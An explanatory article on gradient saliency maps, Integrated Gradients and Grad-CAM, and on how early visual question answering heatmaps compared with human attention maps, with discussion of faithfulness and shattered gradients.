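# Limits of gradient-based saliency and attention maps as explanations of deep networks

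## How gradient heatmaps are computed

A gradient heatmap, also called a saliency map or an attribution map, scores each location in a picture by its importance to one output of a neural network. Researchers usually lay the map over the picture in colour. When a deep network answers "red" to a question about a fire hydrant, it gives no reason for the answer, and the heatmap is an attempt to find out which pixels in the photograph mattered. Computing one takes no retraining or extra labels, only the network's weights and the same calculus that engineers use to train it.

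Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, introduced the basic gradient heatmap for deep image classifiers. Goyal, Mohapatra and colleagues (2016), in *Towards Transparent AI Systems*, applied gradient heatmaps to visual question answering (VQA), where a model answers a free-form question about an image, such as "What color are the girl's shoes?" VQA is a harder case than classification because the relevant part of an image changes with the question. The methods from those years remain in use. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, describe scoring inputs by importance as one of the dominant interfaces between complex models and their users. Birchfield's lecture notes *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026), written largely by an AI model, still cover saliency maps and Grad-CAM, both described below.

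### A VQA network from 2015

*VQA* (2015) defined the task of visual question answering and provided a large dataset for it. It also described a network with an image encoder, a question encoder, a step that fuses their outputs, and a classifier. Goyal and colleagues later used a public implementation of this network for their heatmaps.

The image encoder is VGGNet, a convolutional network already trained to classify photographs into the ImageNet categories. Each convolutional layer slides small filters across its input. The output, called a feature map, is a grid with many channels, each of which has one number at every location. After each convolution, a function called a ReLU turns negative numbers into zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. VGGNet's last convolutional layer has a 14 × 14 grid and several hundred channels. Fully connected layers, in which every output depends on every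 input, then merge the whole grid into a list of 4,096 numbers. That list has no spatial layout, so computing a heatmap requires working backwards to recover position.

The question encoder turns each word into 300 numbers and feeds them in word order to a two-layer LSTM, a recurrent network with a running memory. The LSTM's final states form a list of 2,048 numbers, which another layer reduces to 1,024. A separate layer reduces the image's 4,096 numbers to 1,024 as well. The network then combines the two lists by multiplying them entry by entry.

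The product goes to a classifier with two hidden layers of 1,000 units each. A final softmax converts the scores, one per possible answer, into probabilities. The possible answers are the 1,000 most frequent in the data, which cover 82.67% of all answers in it. Only the question is therefore "free-form", since the network selects its answer from a fixed list. Heatmap methods from image classification were easy to apply to VQA because each answer on the list has a score whose gradient can be computed.

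In *VQA*, the full network correctly answered 57.75% of open-ended questions in the development test set, and the same question encoder without any image correctly answered 50.39%. Some questions, such as what colour a banana is, hardly require the image. A heatmap over the image can only divide the image's contribution to an answer among its regions, and that contribution may be small.

Later designs kept the same overall plan. *Did the Model Understand the Question?* (2018) analysed a network that chooses among 3,000 answers. The network uses its LSTM states to give each image location an attention weight, which sets that location's share of the information taken from the image.

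### The gradient of one answer

Let S be the score of one answer before the softmax, and xᵢ the intensity of one colour at one pixel. The gradient is the list of all the rates ∂S/∂xᵢ, each of which is the change in S per unit change in xᵢ, for a very small change. A 224 × 224 colour image has 150,528 of these rates, three per pixel.

Backpropagation computes the rate of change of the answer's score with respect to every pixel at once. It starts at the score and applies the chain rule layer by layer back to the pixels. Training uses the same procedure to compute how the network's error changes with each weight. For a heatmap, the weights stay fixed and, as Goyal and colleagues point out, the score is for the answer the network predicted, whether or not that answer is correct.

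The fusion step shows how the question gets into a heatmap of the image. If u and v are the image and question lists and z their product, then zₖ = uₖvₖ, and the chain rule gives

∂S/∂uₖ = vₖ · ∂S/∂zₖ

Each derivative with respect to the image includes a factor computed from the question, so two questions about the same photograph produce different gradients, even for the same answer.

Simonyan and colleagues justified the use of gradients with a linear model. If S were simply a weighted sum of the pixels plus a constant, the size of each weight would measure the importance of its pixel. A deep network is far from linear, but close to a given image x⁰ a linear function approximates it:

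S(x) ≈ S(x⁰) + Σᵢ wᵢ(xᵢ − x⁰ᵢ), where wᵢ = ∂S/∂xᵢ at x⁰

The approximation holds only in the neighbourhood of that image, and most of the trouble with gradients as explanations begins here.

There is also a choice of what to differentiate. Simonyan and colleagues used the score before the softmax, while Goyal and colleagues used the probability P after it. The two do not give the same map. With P꜀ for the probability of the chosen answer and S꜀ for its score, the chain rule yields

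∂P꜀/∂xᵢ = P꜀ (∂S꜀/∂xᵢ − Σₖ Pₖ ∂Sₖ/∂xᵢ)

where the sum runs over all answers. A pixel can therefore stand out in a probability map because it affects a rival answer and has no bearing on the chosen one. The whole gradient also shrinks towards zero as the network becomes certain.

### Maps from a single backward pass

The plain gradient map keeps one number per pixel, the largest rate in absolute value among the three colours:

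M(pixel) = max over colours of |∂S/∂x(pixel, colour)|

A gradient heatmap is the same size as the image. A high value marks a pixel where a small change would move the class score a lot. These maps carry some information about where objects are. Simonyan and colleagues used them as the starting point for a procedure that locates objects in the 2013 ImageNet localisation challenge, and got a top-5 error of 46.4%. The winner's error was 29.9%, but the network Simonyan and colleagues used was trained without location labels.

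Taking absolute values of the gradients discards the difference between evidence for and against an answer. Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues (2017) left plain saliency maps out of their comparison in *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks* for this reason. However, the sign can also depend on whether an object is lighter or darker than its background. In *SmoothGrad*, Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017) give the example of a ball, which has a negative gradient when it is dark on a bright background and a positive one when it is white on a dark background, although both are evidence for "ball". They found that absolute values gave clearer maps on photographs.

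Gradient×Input multiplies each rate by the pixel's own value:

R(xᵢ) = xᵢ · ∂S/∂xᵢ

*Not Just a Black Box* (2016) proposed multiplying the gradient by the input as an improvement on plain saliency maps, and interpreted the product as a first-order estimate of how the output would change if the input were set to zero. For a linear model the estimate is exact. The map is the same size as the image, and its values can be positive or negative. It looks sharper than a plain saliency map, but Smilkov and colleagues warn that the sharpness may come from the photograph, since an edge in the picture produces an edge in the product even when the gradient has none. A pixel with value 0 also always scores 0, so if black has the value 0, the map for a black ball on a white background will show nothing on the ball, even when the network recognises it correctly.

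Guided backpropagation changes the backward pass. Springenberg, Dosovitskiy and colleagues (2014) devised it in *Striving for Simplicity* to visualize what activates a neuron in the higher layers of a network. Researchers later used it to explain networks' outputs. Let h be the input to a ReLU on the forward pass and G the gradient that reaches the same ReLU from above on the backward pass. The square brackets below equal 1 if the condition inside them holds and 0 otherwise.

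Ordinary rule: pass on [h > 0] · G

Guided rule: pass on [h > 0] · [G > 0] · G

An older technique, the deconvolutional network, keeps only the condition on G. With invented numbers at four ReLUs the rules compare as follows.

| Forward input h | Gradient from above G | Ordinary | Deconvolution | Guided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| −1 | 0.7 | 0 | 0.7 | 0 |
| 2 | −0.4 | −0.4 | 0 | 0 |
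| −2 | −0.6 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The third row covers neurons that were active and lowered the score. They contribute to the true gradient, but guided backpropagation removes their contribution. This makes the pictures much cleaner, but their values are no longer rates of change of anything. Springenberg and colleagues themselves call the result an "imputed" version of the gradient. *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) describes the inability to identify negative influence as a clear drawback of the guided and deconvolution rules. In the 2015 VQA network, the altered rule affects only the image side because the language side has no ReLUs. Goyal and colleagues therefore obtained true gradients for the words of the question and altered ones for the pixels.

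### Averages over many images

SmoothGrad and Integrated Gradients both average gradients from many versions of the input. They get those versions in different ways and for different reasons.

SmoothGrad addresses visual noise. Plain gradient maps tend to look like scattered dots, and Smilkov and colleagues conjecture that the gradient fluctuates sharply between images that look identical to a person. Their remedy is to add random noise to the image n times and average the maps:

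M̂(x) = (1/n) Σ M(x + noise)

The noise comes from a normal distribution with mean zero. Smilkov and colleagues recommend a standard deviation of 10–20% of the range from the lowest to the highest pixel value, and they saw little further change beyond about 50 samples. The procedure works with any other gradient method, and the map is the same size as the image. Smilkov and colleagues judged the maps by eye. In a random sample of 200 images, they found SmoothGrad consistently more coherent than the plain gradient or Integrated Gradients. Guided backpropagation gave the sharpest maps but often failed on images with a uniform background.

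Integrated Gradients addresses saturation. A function saturates when it has levelled off: the input has had its effect, and small changes to it no longer matter. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, give a minimal example with one input and one ReLU:

f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x)

The function f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x) rises linearly from 0 at x = 0 to 1 at x = 1, where the ReLU switches off, and then stays at 1. At x = 2 the input has plainly produced the output, since f went from 0 to 1 as x went from 0 to 2. But the function is flat there, so the gradient is 0. Gradient×Input gives 2 × 0 = 0, and guided backpropagation also gives 0 because the ReLU is off. SmoothGrad hardly helps. With noise of standard deviation 0.4, which is 20% of the range from 0 to 2, only about six samples in a thousand fall below 1, where the gradient is nonzero. An average over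 50 samples is therefore exactly 0 roughly three times in four.

This can happen in many places in a deep network. For example, the classifier of the 2015 VQA network uses tanh units, which flatten out for large positive and large negative inputs.

Sundararajan and colleagues avoid the flat spot by starting somewhere else. They choose a reference input x′ that stands for the absence of information, usually a black image, and move in a straight line from it to the real input x. Along the way they add up the gradients:

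IG(xᵢ) = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) · ∫₀¹ ∂S/∂xᵢ at the point x′ + α(x − x′) dα

In the example, the path runs from the reference, 0, to the input, 2. The gradient is 1 on the first half of the path and 0 on the second, so its average is ½ and Integrated Gradients gives 2 × ½ = 1, which equals the rise in the output. In general, the scores of all inputs add up to S(x) − S(x′), a property known as completeness.

In practice, a computer replaces the integral with a sum over a finite number of steps. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 steps usually approximate the integral to within 5%, and they advise developers to check the total against the difference in output. This check is useful because 20 steps can be too few. In the example above, 20 steps give 0.9 and 300 steps give 0.993, if the gradient at the corner x = 1 is taken as zero.

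With a black reference, the factor (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) is zero for every black pixel, so the black ball disappears from this heatmap too. Completeness also doesn't determine how to divide the credit among the inputs. For the function min(x₁, x₂), with reference (0, 0) and input (1, 3), Integrated Gradients gives the whole output of 1 to x₁, because x₁ is the smaller value all along the path. The Shapley–Shubik method from economics, which averages over the orders in which the inputs could be introduced, gives each input ½. Both attributions sum to 1, as completeness requires. Sundararajan and colleagues prove that Integrated Gradients is the only single-path method that always treats interchangeable inputs alike, but concede that preferring one result over the other here is "somewhat subjective".

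### Grad-CAM

All the methods so far follow the gradient back to the pixels. *Grad-CAM* (Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues, 2016) stops at the last convolutional layer. Deeper convolutional layers respond to more meaningful features, such as parts of objects, but the fully connected layers after them lose spatial information. The last convolutional layer should therefore offer the best compromise between meaning and position.

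Let Aᵏ be channel k of that layer and Z the number of grid locations. Grad-CAM gives each channel a weight, the average of its gradient over the grid:

αₖ = (1/Z) Σ over locations of ∂S/∂Aᵏ(location)

It then adds the channels together with these weights and sets negative totals to zero:

L(location) = ReLU(Σₖ αₖ Aᵏ(location))

Suppose a layer has two channels with weights 0.5 and −1. At one location the channel values are 4 and 0, so the weighted sum is 2. At another they are 0 and 2, so the sum is −2, and the final ReLU replaces it with 0. Selvaraju and colleagues include the ReLU because they want only features that raise the chosen score. They argue that negative locations probably belong to other categories, and the maps located objects less well without the ReLU.

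The Grad-CAM map has the same dimensions as the layer's grid, 14 × 14 for VGGNet, and software stretches it smoothly over the photograph. Each cell covers 16 × 16 pixels of a 224 × 224 image, so the soft edges in a Grad-CAM picture come from the stretching. For finer detail, Selvaraju and colleagues multiply the enlarged map by a guided backpropagation map and call the result Guided Grad-CAM.

S can be the score of any answer, so one can also compute maps for answers the network did not give. Selvaraju and colleagues computed maps for three answers to a question about the colour of a fire hydrant in a photograph. The map for "red" covered the hydrant's red lower part, the map for "yellow" covered its yellow cap, and the map for "yellow and red" covered the whole hydrant. Guided backpropagation, in contrast, produces nearly identical pictures for different categories in the same image.

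Grad-CAM generalises an earlier method, Class Activation Mapping (CAM), which works only for networks that average each channel over the grid and feed the averages straight into a linear classifier. For these networks, the map is exact in the sense that its values before the final ReLU add up to the answer's score, apart from the classifier's constant term and a fixed factor. A VQA network has fully connected layers, a fusion step and further hidden layers after the grid, so one average weight per channel is only an approximation and ignores how the gradient varies between locations.

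| Method | Gradient with respect to | Backward passes | Size of map |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | Pixels | 1 | Image |
| Gradient×Input | Pixels | 1 | Image |
| Guided backpropagation | Pixels, with the altered ReLU rule | 1 | Image |
| SmoothGrad | Pixels of noisy copies | About 50 | Image |
| Integrated Gradients | Pixels of steps between reference and image | 20–300 | Image |
| Grad-CAM | Last convolutional layer | 1, partial | Grid of that layer (14 × 14 in VGGNet) |

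### Sensitivity and contribution

Some of these methods measure local sensitivity, or how a tiny change to a pixel would affect the network's output, while others measure contribution, or how much of the output the pixel produced.

Ancona and colleagues use an investment example to distinguish an input's gradient from its contribution to the output. A model predicts capital in ten years as C = 1.05x₁ + 10x₂, where x₁ and x₂ are the sums invested in two funds. The gradient is 1.05 for the first fund and 10 for the second, so an extra dollar is better invested in the second. But if an investor holds $100,000 in the first fund and $1,000 in the second, the first contributes $105,000 to the final capital and the second only $10,000. Gradient and contribution rank the funds in opposite orders, even though the model is linear and both calculations are exact.

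*Investigating the fidelity of explainable artificial intelligence methods* (2022) notes that sensitivity and contribution also differ in their units, since sensitivity is measured in output per unit of input and contribution in output alone. The paper gives the example of sin(X₁) + cos(X₂). At X₁ = X₂ = 0, the output is 1 and comes entirely from the cosine term, but the slope is 1 for X₁ and 0 for X₂.

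Plain gradients and SmoothGrad measure sensitivity. Gradient×Input estimates contribution relative to zero, and Integrated Gradients estimates it relative to a chosen reference. Grad-CAM multiplies a gradient by an activation, so it is closer to a measure of contribution, but in most networks it does not satisfy completeness. Guided backpropagation measures neither, because its values are not true gradients. Researchers in some fields distinguish carefully between sensitivity and contribution. *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression* (2026) uses plain gradients to measure sensitivity and suggests following up by strengthening a feature that the map highlights, such as a low-pressure system, to see whether the forecast responds as physics would predict. To explain an answer that a network has already given, people usually want contribution, but a plain gradient map shows sensitivity.

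*Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization* (2019) proves that no map can do both jobs, even under weak definitions of the two. The argument is that a linear function of D inputs has D + 1 parameters, one weight for each input and a constant, so a map with D numbers cannot hold all the information about it.

Even a heatmap meant only to show contributions cannot fully describe how inputs affect a deep network's output, because the inputs act together and one number per pixel cannot represent their joint effects. Ancona and colleagues define a property called Sensitivity-n, which a method has if, for every set of n inputs, their scores add up to the change in output caused by setting those inputs to zero. They prove that neither Gradient×Input nor Integrated Gradients can have this property for every n unless the network behaves linearly. Sarpong and Commey conclude more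 broadly in their survey that no attribution method is free of assumptions, and they ask researchers to report the reference, path and other choices along with the heatmap.

Fel (2024) observes in *Sparks of Explainability* that heatmaps show where a model focuses but not what it perceives there. If a heatmap has a bright patch on a hydrant, the network may have detected the hydrant's colour, its shape or the pavement behind it.

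### Faithfulness and plausibility

*Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (2020) distinguishes an explanation's faithfulness, which is how accurately it reflects the model's reasoning process, from its plausibility, which is how convincing it is to people. An explanation can have either one without the other. The paper gives the example of a separate text generator that has learned to imitate human explanations. Its output will sound right but may have no connection to what the model did. The paper argues that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case when the explanation has legal consequences.

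It is easy to confuse a plausible heatmap with a faithful one. When a network answers "red" to a question about a hydrant's colour, a map that covers the hydrant looks right to anyone who knows where the hydrant is. The same map would look just as plausible if the network had guessed "red" mainly from the wording of the question, but it would misrepresent the reason for the answer. A map can also look wrong and still be faithful. Smilkov and colleagues admit that nobody can tell in advance whether scattered dots are an artefact or a true description of a network that relies on scattered pixels. Removing the dots therefore makes the map more plausible, but not necessarily more faithful.

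Ancona and colleagues object that judging heatmaps by eye favours methods that match the viewer's expectations over methods that may follow the network more closely. Selvaraju and colleagues see an unavoidable trade-off between faithfulness and readability, because a fully faithful explanation would be the entire description of the model, which nobody could read.

Measuring faithfulness directly is hard because the true importance of each pixel is unknown. One can remove the highlighted pixels and measure the change in the network's score, but the score may drop only because the altered image is unlike the training data. Sundararajan and colleagues report that no empirical test they could think of separated the effects of altered data from flaws in the network or the heatmap method, so they turned to axioms such as completeness. Wang and colleagues consider such axioms necessary and desirable,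 but caution that a method can satisfy them without giving a meaningful or useful explanation.

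## Early VQA heatmaps compared with where people look

Nobody knows the true importance of each pixel to a network, so the first researchers to evaluate VQA heatmaps used people as the reference. They checked whether a heatmap is bright where a person needs to look to answer the same question. In *Human Attention in Visual Question Answering*, Das, Agrawal et al. (2016) collected maps of where people looked and compared them with the attention weights of two VQA networks. In the same year, Goyal et al. and Selvaraju et al. compared gradient heatmaps with the same human maps.

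### The human attention maps

Das and colleagues recruited about 800 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. Each worker saw a blurred photograph and a question, and dragged the mouse over parts of the photograph to sharpen them. Repeated strokes sharpened a region further. The resulting human attention map records which regions the worker chose to sharpen, not where their eyes moved.

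Das and colleagues tried three versions of the task and tested each by asking a second group of people to answer the questions from the partly sharpened pictures. In the first version, workers did not know the answer and often stopped sharpening too early. For example, a worker asked how many players were visible might find two and miss a third. The second group answered 75.2% of questions correctly. In the second version, workers saw the correct answer and sharpened only as much as someone else would need to answer the question. This raised the second group's accuracy to 78.7%, close to the 80.0% that people reached with the original photographs. In the third version, workers also saw the original photograph, and accuracy fell to 71.2%. The team chose the second version and collected maps for 58,475 training and 1,374 validation question-image pairs.

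A human map therefore marks a region that is roughly sufficient for the correct answer, though other regions may be too. Das and colleagues note that any larger region containing it is also sufficient, and that the smallest sufficient region is hard to define in pixels because people can often still answer when random pixels are missing. The maps also contain some noise from workers who sharpened irrelevant regions, according to *A Framework for Generating Artificial Datasets to Validate Absolute and Relative Position Concepts* (2025).

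How researchers record human attention also matters. *HumanVQA* (2026) includes a preliminary comparison with webcam gaze recordings from 20 participants. In its examples, gaze was diffuse when people saw the image first and concentrated on relevant regions when they saw the question first.

### Rank correlation

To compare two maps, Das and colleagues shrink both to a 14 × 14 grid, rank the 196 cells from brightest to darkest and correlate the two rankings. They use ranks because a network's attention weights can be made more peaked or more even by changing one parameter, without changing their order. If no cells tie, the rank correlation is

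ρ = 1 − 6 Σ d² / (n(n² − 1))

where n = 196 and d is the difference between a cell's ranks in the two maps. The value is 1 for the same order, −1 for the reverse order and about 0 for unrelated maps.

Rank correlation gives cells in the background as much weight as cells in the most important region. If a person sharpens 20 of the 196 cells and a heatmap highlights the same 20, but the order of the cells is otherwise random in both maps, the correlation will average 0.27. This is an extreme case, because real human maps fade gradually at the edges, but it shows that two maps can have a low rank correlation even when they agree well about the most important region.

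A map's smoothness also affects its score. *Attention Alignment Between Humans and Vision-Language Models* (Christian, Haputhanthri and colleagues, 2026) compared the attention weights of four image-captioning networks with people's eye fixations, also by rank correlation. Blurring the networks' maps improved the agreement for all four.

### Attention weights and the centre of the image

Das and colleagues tested two VQA networks that assign an attention weight to each image location. The Stacked Attention Network's weights had a mean correlation of 0.249 with the human maps. The Hierarchical Co-Attention Network, then the top entry in the VQA Challenge, computes separate image weights from the question's words, its phrases and the whole question. Their mean correlations with the human maps were 0.246, 0.256 and 0.264, respectively. Maps made by different people for the same question had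 a mean correlation of 0.623.

As a baseline, Das and colleagues used a saliency model by Judd and colleagues that predicts where people's eyes land when they look freely at an image for three seconds. It scored 0.497, far above both VQA networks, even though it takes no question as input. Das and colleagues concluded that current attention models "do not seem to be 'looking' at the same regions as humans". They also noted that the more accurate network's heatmaps matched people's attention slightly better, although two networks are too few to establish a trend.

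Much of the saliency model's agreement with the human maps comes from a shared bias towards the centre of the image. Das and colleagues suggest that the people who wrote the VQA questions, who could see the photographs, tended to ask about salient objects near the centre. An artificial map that is simply bright in the centre correlated at 0.458 with the human maps and 0.877 with the saliency model's maps.

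To remove this centre bias, Das and colleagues discarded every human map that correlated positively with the centre map. On the remaining pairs, the saliency model's score fell to −0.063, while the Co-Attention Network's question-level weights scored 0.114 and the Stacked Attention Network's scored 0.038. Das and colleagues found this promising because the attention models, which use the question, now beat the saliency model, which does not. But the selection removed the cases in which a centre-heavy map could do well, so the saliency model was almost certain to score poorly. The Co-Attention Network's agreement with people also fell by more than half.

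Christian and colleagues used a gentler correction that keeps every image and calculates how much agreement remains after accounting for the centre. Their centre map was the average of where people looked in all the other images. When people had to describe the scene, this map reached 94% of the agreement between people, more than any of the four networks. After the correction, the best network fell from 89% to 54%. All four still agreed with people better than chance, so their maps carried some information about the particular image.

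A network can exceed the 0.623 agreement between people. *Exploring Human-like Attention Supervision in Visual Question Answering* (2017) describes one that learned to imitate the human maps and scored 0.045 higher. A prediction close to the average person's map can agree with individuals better than they agree with one another, since each individual map has its own quirks.

### Guided backpropagation and occlusion

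Goyal and colleagues studied the 2015 VQA network, which has no attention weights. They used the same linear approximation as Simonyan and colleagues, but applied it to the probability f of the predicted answer and to both the image i and the question q, close to the actual inputs i₀ and q₀:

f(i, q) ≈ f(i₀, q₀) + (i − i₀) · ∂f/∂i + (q − q₀) · ∂f/∂q

Goyal and colleagues estimated importance with guided backpropagation and with occlusion, which covers part of the input and measures how the answer changes. For images, neither method gives the derivative in the formula, because guided backpropagation discards part of the gradient and covering a patch is not a small change.

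For occlusion, Goyal and colleagues divided the image into a 16 × 16 grid and covered one cell at a time with a grey patch, the average colour of the ImageNet photographs. The question stayed the same. Each cell's score is the resulting fall in the probability of the original answer:

importance(cell) = P(answer | whole image) − P(answer | image with the cell covered)

Covering each patch in turn takes 256 extra runs of the network. In a photograph 224 pixels wide, each patch is 14 pixels wide, so most of a large object stays visible when one patch is covered. Selvaraju and colleagues tried patches from 10 to 90 pixels wide on an image classifier and found that 35 pixels gave a good balance between sharpness and smoothness.

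Goyal and colleagues took the absolute values of their maps and shrank them to 14 × 14 before comparing them with human maps. Absolute values do not distinguish a patch that hid evidence for the answer from one that hid evidence against it, whereas human maps mark only regions that help answer the question.

On the 1,374 validation pairs, the mean rank correlation with the human maps was 0.292 for guided backpropagation and 0.173 for occlusion. Goyal and colleagues called both correlations weak and concluded that VQA networks without attention "may be implicitly attending to relevant regions". However, their table compares the heatmaps only with random maps, which score zero, and with other people's maps. It leaves out the saliency model and the centre map, which both scored higher than either heatmap.

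Occlusion scored lower than guided backpropagation even though it directly measures how the network responds to a change in the image. The small patches may be part of the reason. Still, the result is a reason not to use agreement with people to choose the method that best describes the network.

### Which words in the question mattered

Goyal and colleagues measured the importance of each word in the question in two ways. They computed each word's gradient, which is a true gradient because the language side of the network has no ReLUs. They also deleted one word at a time and recorded the change in the answer's probability. In one example, "vegetable" was the most important word for the answer "broccoli".

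There were no human attention maps for questions, so Goyal and colleagues sorted the words by part of speech and calculated how often each type was the most important in its question. Question words such as "what" and "how" came first, followed by adjectives and nouns. Goyal and colleagues took this as a sign that the language side of the network had learned to focus on appropriate words. That is plausible, but a network that ignored the photograph and guessed a likely colour whenever a question contained "what color" would depend on the same words.

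Covering or deleting parts of the input often changed the network's answer. Goyal and colleagues used the number of such changes to predict whether the network would answer correctly, and they report that these predictions were right 72% of the time. The network in the original VQA paper answered about 58% of questions correctly, so always predicting success would be right about 58% of the time. The improvement is useful, but it comes from how easily the answer changes and is not evidence that the heatmaps highlight the right places.

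### Grad-CAM on VQA

Selvaraju and colleagues applied Grad-CAM to the same VQA network and the same 1,374 pairs, and found a correlation of 0.136 with the human maps. They concluded that VQA networks without attention are "surprisingly good" at locating the regions needed for an answer. The correlation is too weak to support such a strong claim. It is reliably above zero but accounts for less than 2% of the variation in ranks, and a map that highlights the centre of every photograph correlates much more strongly with the human maps.

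| Map | Depends on the question | Mean rank correlation with human maps | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Another person's map | Yes | 0.623 | Das and colleagues |
| Judd saliency model | No | 0.497 | Das and colleagues |
| Bright centre | No | 0.458 | Das and colleagues |
| Guided backpropagation | Yes | 0.292 | Goyal and colleagues |
| Co-Attention Network, question level | Yes | 0.264 | Das and colleagues |
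| Stacked Attention Network | Yes | 0.249 | Das and colleagues |
| Occlusion | Yes | 0.173 | Goyal and colleagues |
| Grad-CAM | Yes | 0.136 | Selvaraju and colleagues |
| Random | No | 0.000 | Das and colleagues |

The figures for Grad-CAM (0.136) and guided backpropagation (0.292) are only roughly comparable. Both teams used the same public VQA model, the same pairs and the ranking procedure of Das and colleagues, but they computed their heatmaps differently. Goyal and colleagues differentiated the probability after the softmax and took absolute values. Grad-CAM starts from the score before the softmax and sets negative totals to zero, which can leave many cells tied. Selvaraju and colleagues also showed VQA heatmaps for three image encoders but did not state which one produced the 0.136. The gap could come from any of these differences or from the heatmap methods themselves.

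Guided backpropagation's higher score in the comparison with people does not make it the more faithful method. Selvaraju and colleagues also compared both methods with occlusion maps, using image classifiers and 2,510 photographs. There the order was reversed, with a rank correlation of 0.254 for Grad-CAM and 0.168 for guided backpropagation. Selvaraju and colleagues observed that guided backpropagation's pictures barely change with the category, so the method may agree with people because it outlines conspicuous objects, whatever the question.

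Selvaraju and colleagues also made Grad-CAM maps for a version of the Hierarchical Co-Attention Network whose image encoder was a 200-layer ResNet, a convolutional network with shortcut connections between layers. They show these maps as pictures and report no correlation with human attention. The maps changed little between most neighbouring layers, but more where the network reduces the dimensions of its feature maps. In a 200-layer ResNet trained to classify photographs, Grad-CAM located a cat and a dog correctly at the last layers but failed at earlier ones. The pictures show that Grad-CAM can be applied to such a complicated network, but they do not test whether its maps are faithful.

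### What agreement with people can establish

Agreement with a human map measures plausibility. It would also measure faithfulness if a network had to use the same evidence as a person, but a network can often succeed with other evidence. *GLIMPSE* (Shen, 2025) describes a vision-language model that correctly identified a clay tennis court. People had sharpened the player, while Shen's heatmap highlighted the orange surface and the lines. Selvaraju and colleagues describe a VQA network that answered "tennis ball" when asked what a person was hitting, although the heatmap did not highlight the ball. They infer that the network guessed from the context. If so, the heatmap correctly left out the ball, but this would lower its score for agreement with human attention.

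Wrong answers cause a similar problem. The workers who made the human maps knew the correct answer, whereas Goyal and colleagues explained whatever answer the network gave. A faithful heatmap for a wrong answer need not match the evidence for the right one, yet Goyal and colleagues report only one average across right and wrong answers.

The correlation depends on the heatmap method as well as the network. Shen used the human maps of Das and colleagues to test several methods on one model, Qwen2.5-VL with 32 billion parameters. Grad-CAM scored 0.020, and Shen's own method, GLIMPSE, scored 0.250. Another method, which combines gradients with attention weights, scored −0.153 when applied to all layers and 0.171 when applied to the last 12. Because the model was the same throughout, a low score cannot by itself show that a network uses different regions from people. Xing, Kuo and colleagues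 (2025), in *Where do Large Vision-Language Models Look at when Answering Questions?*, go further and call human attention "not very relevant for analyzing models", because deep networks often reach their decisions differently.

Better controls would have made the 2016 results easier to interpret. One is to compute the same heatmaps for an untrained copy of the VQA network with random weights. If these agreed with people nearly as well, the agreement would come from the photographs and the network's design rather than from what it had learned. This control matters especially for guided backpropagation, since later tests found that its heatmaps can change little when the weights are scrambled. A correction for bias towards the centre of the image is also necessary, and neither Goyal and colleagues nor Selvaraju and colleagues report one.

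Another useful control is to swap the tasks. In one photograph of a game from Das and colleagues, people sharpened the floor when asked about the surface and the player when asked which game it was. A model's heatmap for the surface question should match the human map for that question better than the human map for the other. *Emergent Goal-Directed Attention in Large Vision-Language Models* (2026) includes a test of this kind, using maps made from the attention weights of two models. When one of them, Gemma, had to search for an object, its maps had a mean correlation of 0.63 with the fixations of people who were also searching, but only 0.07 with those of people viewing the same images freely. A general preference for the centre or for conspicuous objects could hardly produce such a difference. None of the three VQA papers from 2016 reports a swap like this.

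Human maps can still be informative about a network that answers well. Shen removed patches from images in order of importance and measured how quickly Qwen2.5-VL's confidence in its response fell, with lower scores meaning a faster fall. With up to 30% of patches removed, the human maps scored 0.589, GLIMPSE 0.617 and Grad-CAM 0.782. The regions that people chose therefore affected this model's confidence at least as much as those highlighted by any of the heatmaps. The same assumption is less safe for the 2015 VQA network, because its question encoder alone could answer about half of the questions without an image.

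## Why gradients become noisy in deep networks

Smilkov and colleagues conjectured that sharp fluctuations in the gradient cause the scattered dots in plain gradient maps. Later mathematical work explains how a deep network can produce such fluctuations. It also gives reasons to doubt that averaging the fluctuations away, as SmoothGrad does, is always appropriate, and to doubt that the gradient of a score describes the network's behaviour at all.

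### Layers and switches

Take a network with L layers of ReLUs. Let W₁ to W_L be the layers' weight matrices and w the list of weights that turns the last layer into the score S of one answer. By the chain rule, the gradient of the score with respect to the pixels is

∇S(x) = W₁ᵀ D₁ W₂ᵀ D₂ … W_Lᵀ D_L w

Each D is a diagonal matrix with a 1 for every ReLU that the image turns on and a 0 for every ReLU that is off. Only these matrices vary between images, because the weights are fixed. As long as no ReLU turns on or off, the network is exactly linear and the gradient is constant. When one does, all the products of weights along paths through that ReLU appear in or disappear from the gradient, so the gradient jumps even though the score changes continuously.

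Depth can multiply these jumps very quickly. Consider a layer that takes one brightness value between 0 and 1 and computes

T(x) = 2·ReLU(x) − 4·ReLU(x − ½)

The output rises from 0 to 1 and then falls back to 0, so the slope is 2 on the first half and −2 on the second. Feeding the output into an identical layer doubles the number of straight pieces and makes each twice as steep. After L layers the function has 2ᴸ pieces, with slopes that alternate between 2ᴸ and −2ᴸ. Eight layers give 256 pieces, each about as wide as one brightness step in an ordinary digital photograph. The output stays between 0 and 1, but its gradient switches between 256 and −256 when the brightness changes by a single step. Training is unlikely to produce exactly these weights, but the example needs only two ReLUs per layer, and real networks have thousands.

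### Shattered gradients

*The Shattered Gradients Problem* (Balduzzi, Frean and colleagues, 2017) measured this effect in networks with random weights. Each network took one number as input and produced one number as output, with 200 ReLUs in each hidden layer. The gradient was computed at 256 evenly spaced inputs between −2 and 2. A linear network would have the same gradient at every input. With one hidden layer, the gradient drifted like a random walk, in which each value is close to the one before. With 24 layers, it looked like white noise, so the gradient at one input did not help predict the gradient at the next. The gradient of a 50-layer residual network, which has shortcut connections, fell between these two patterns.

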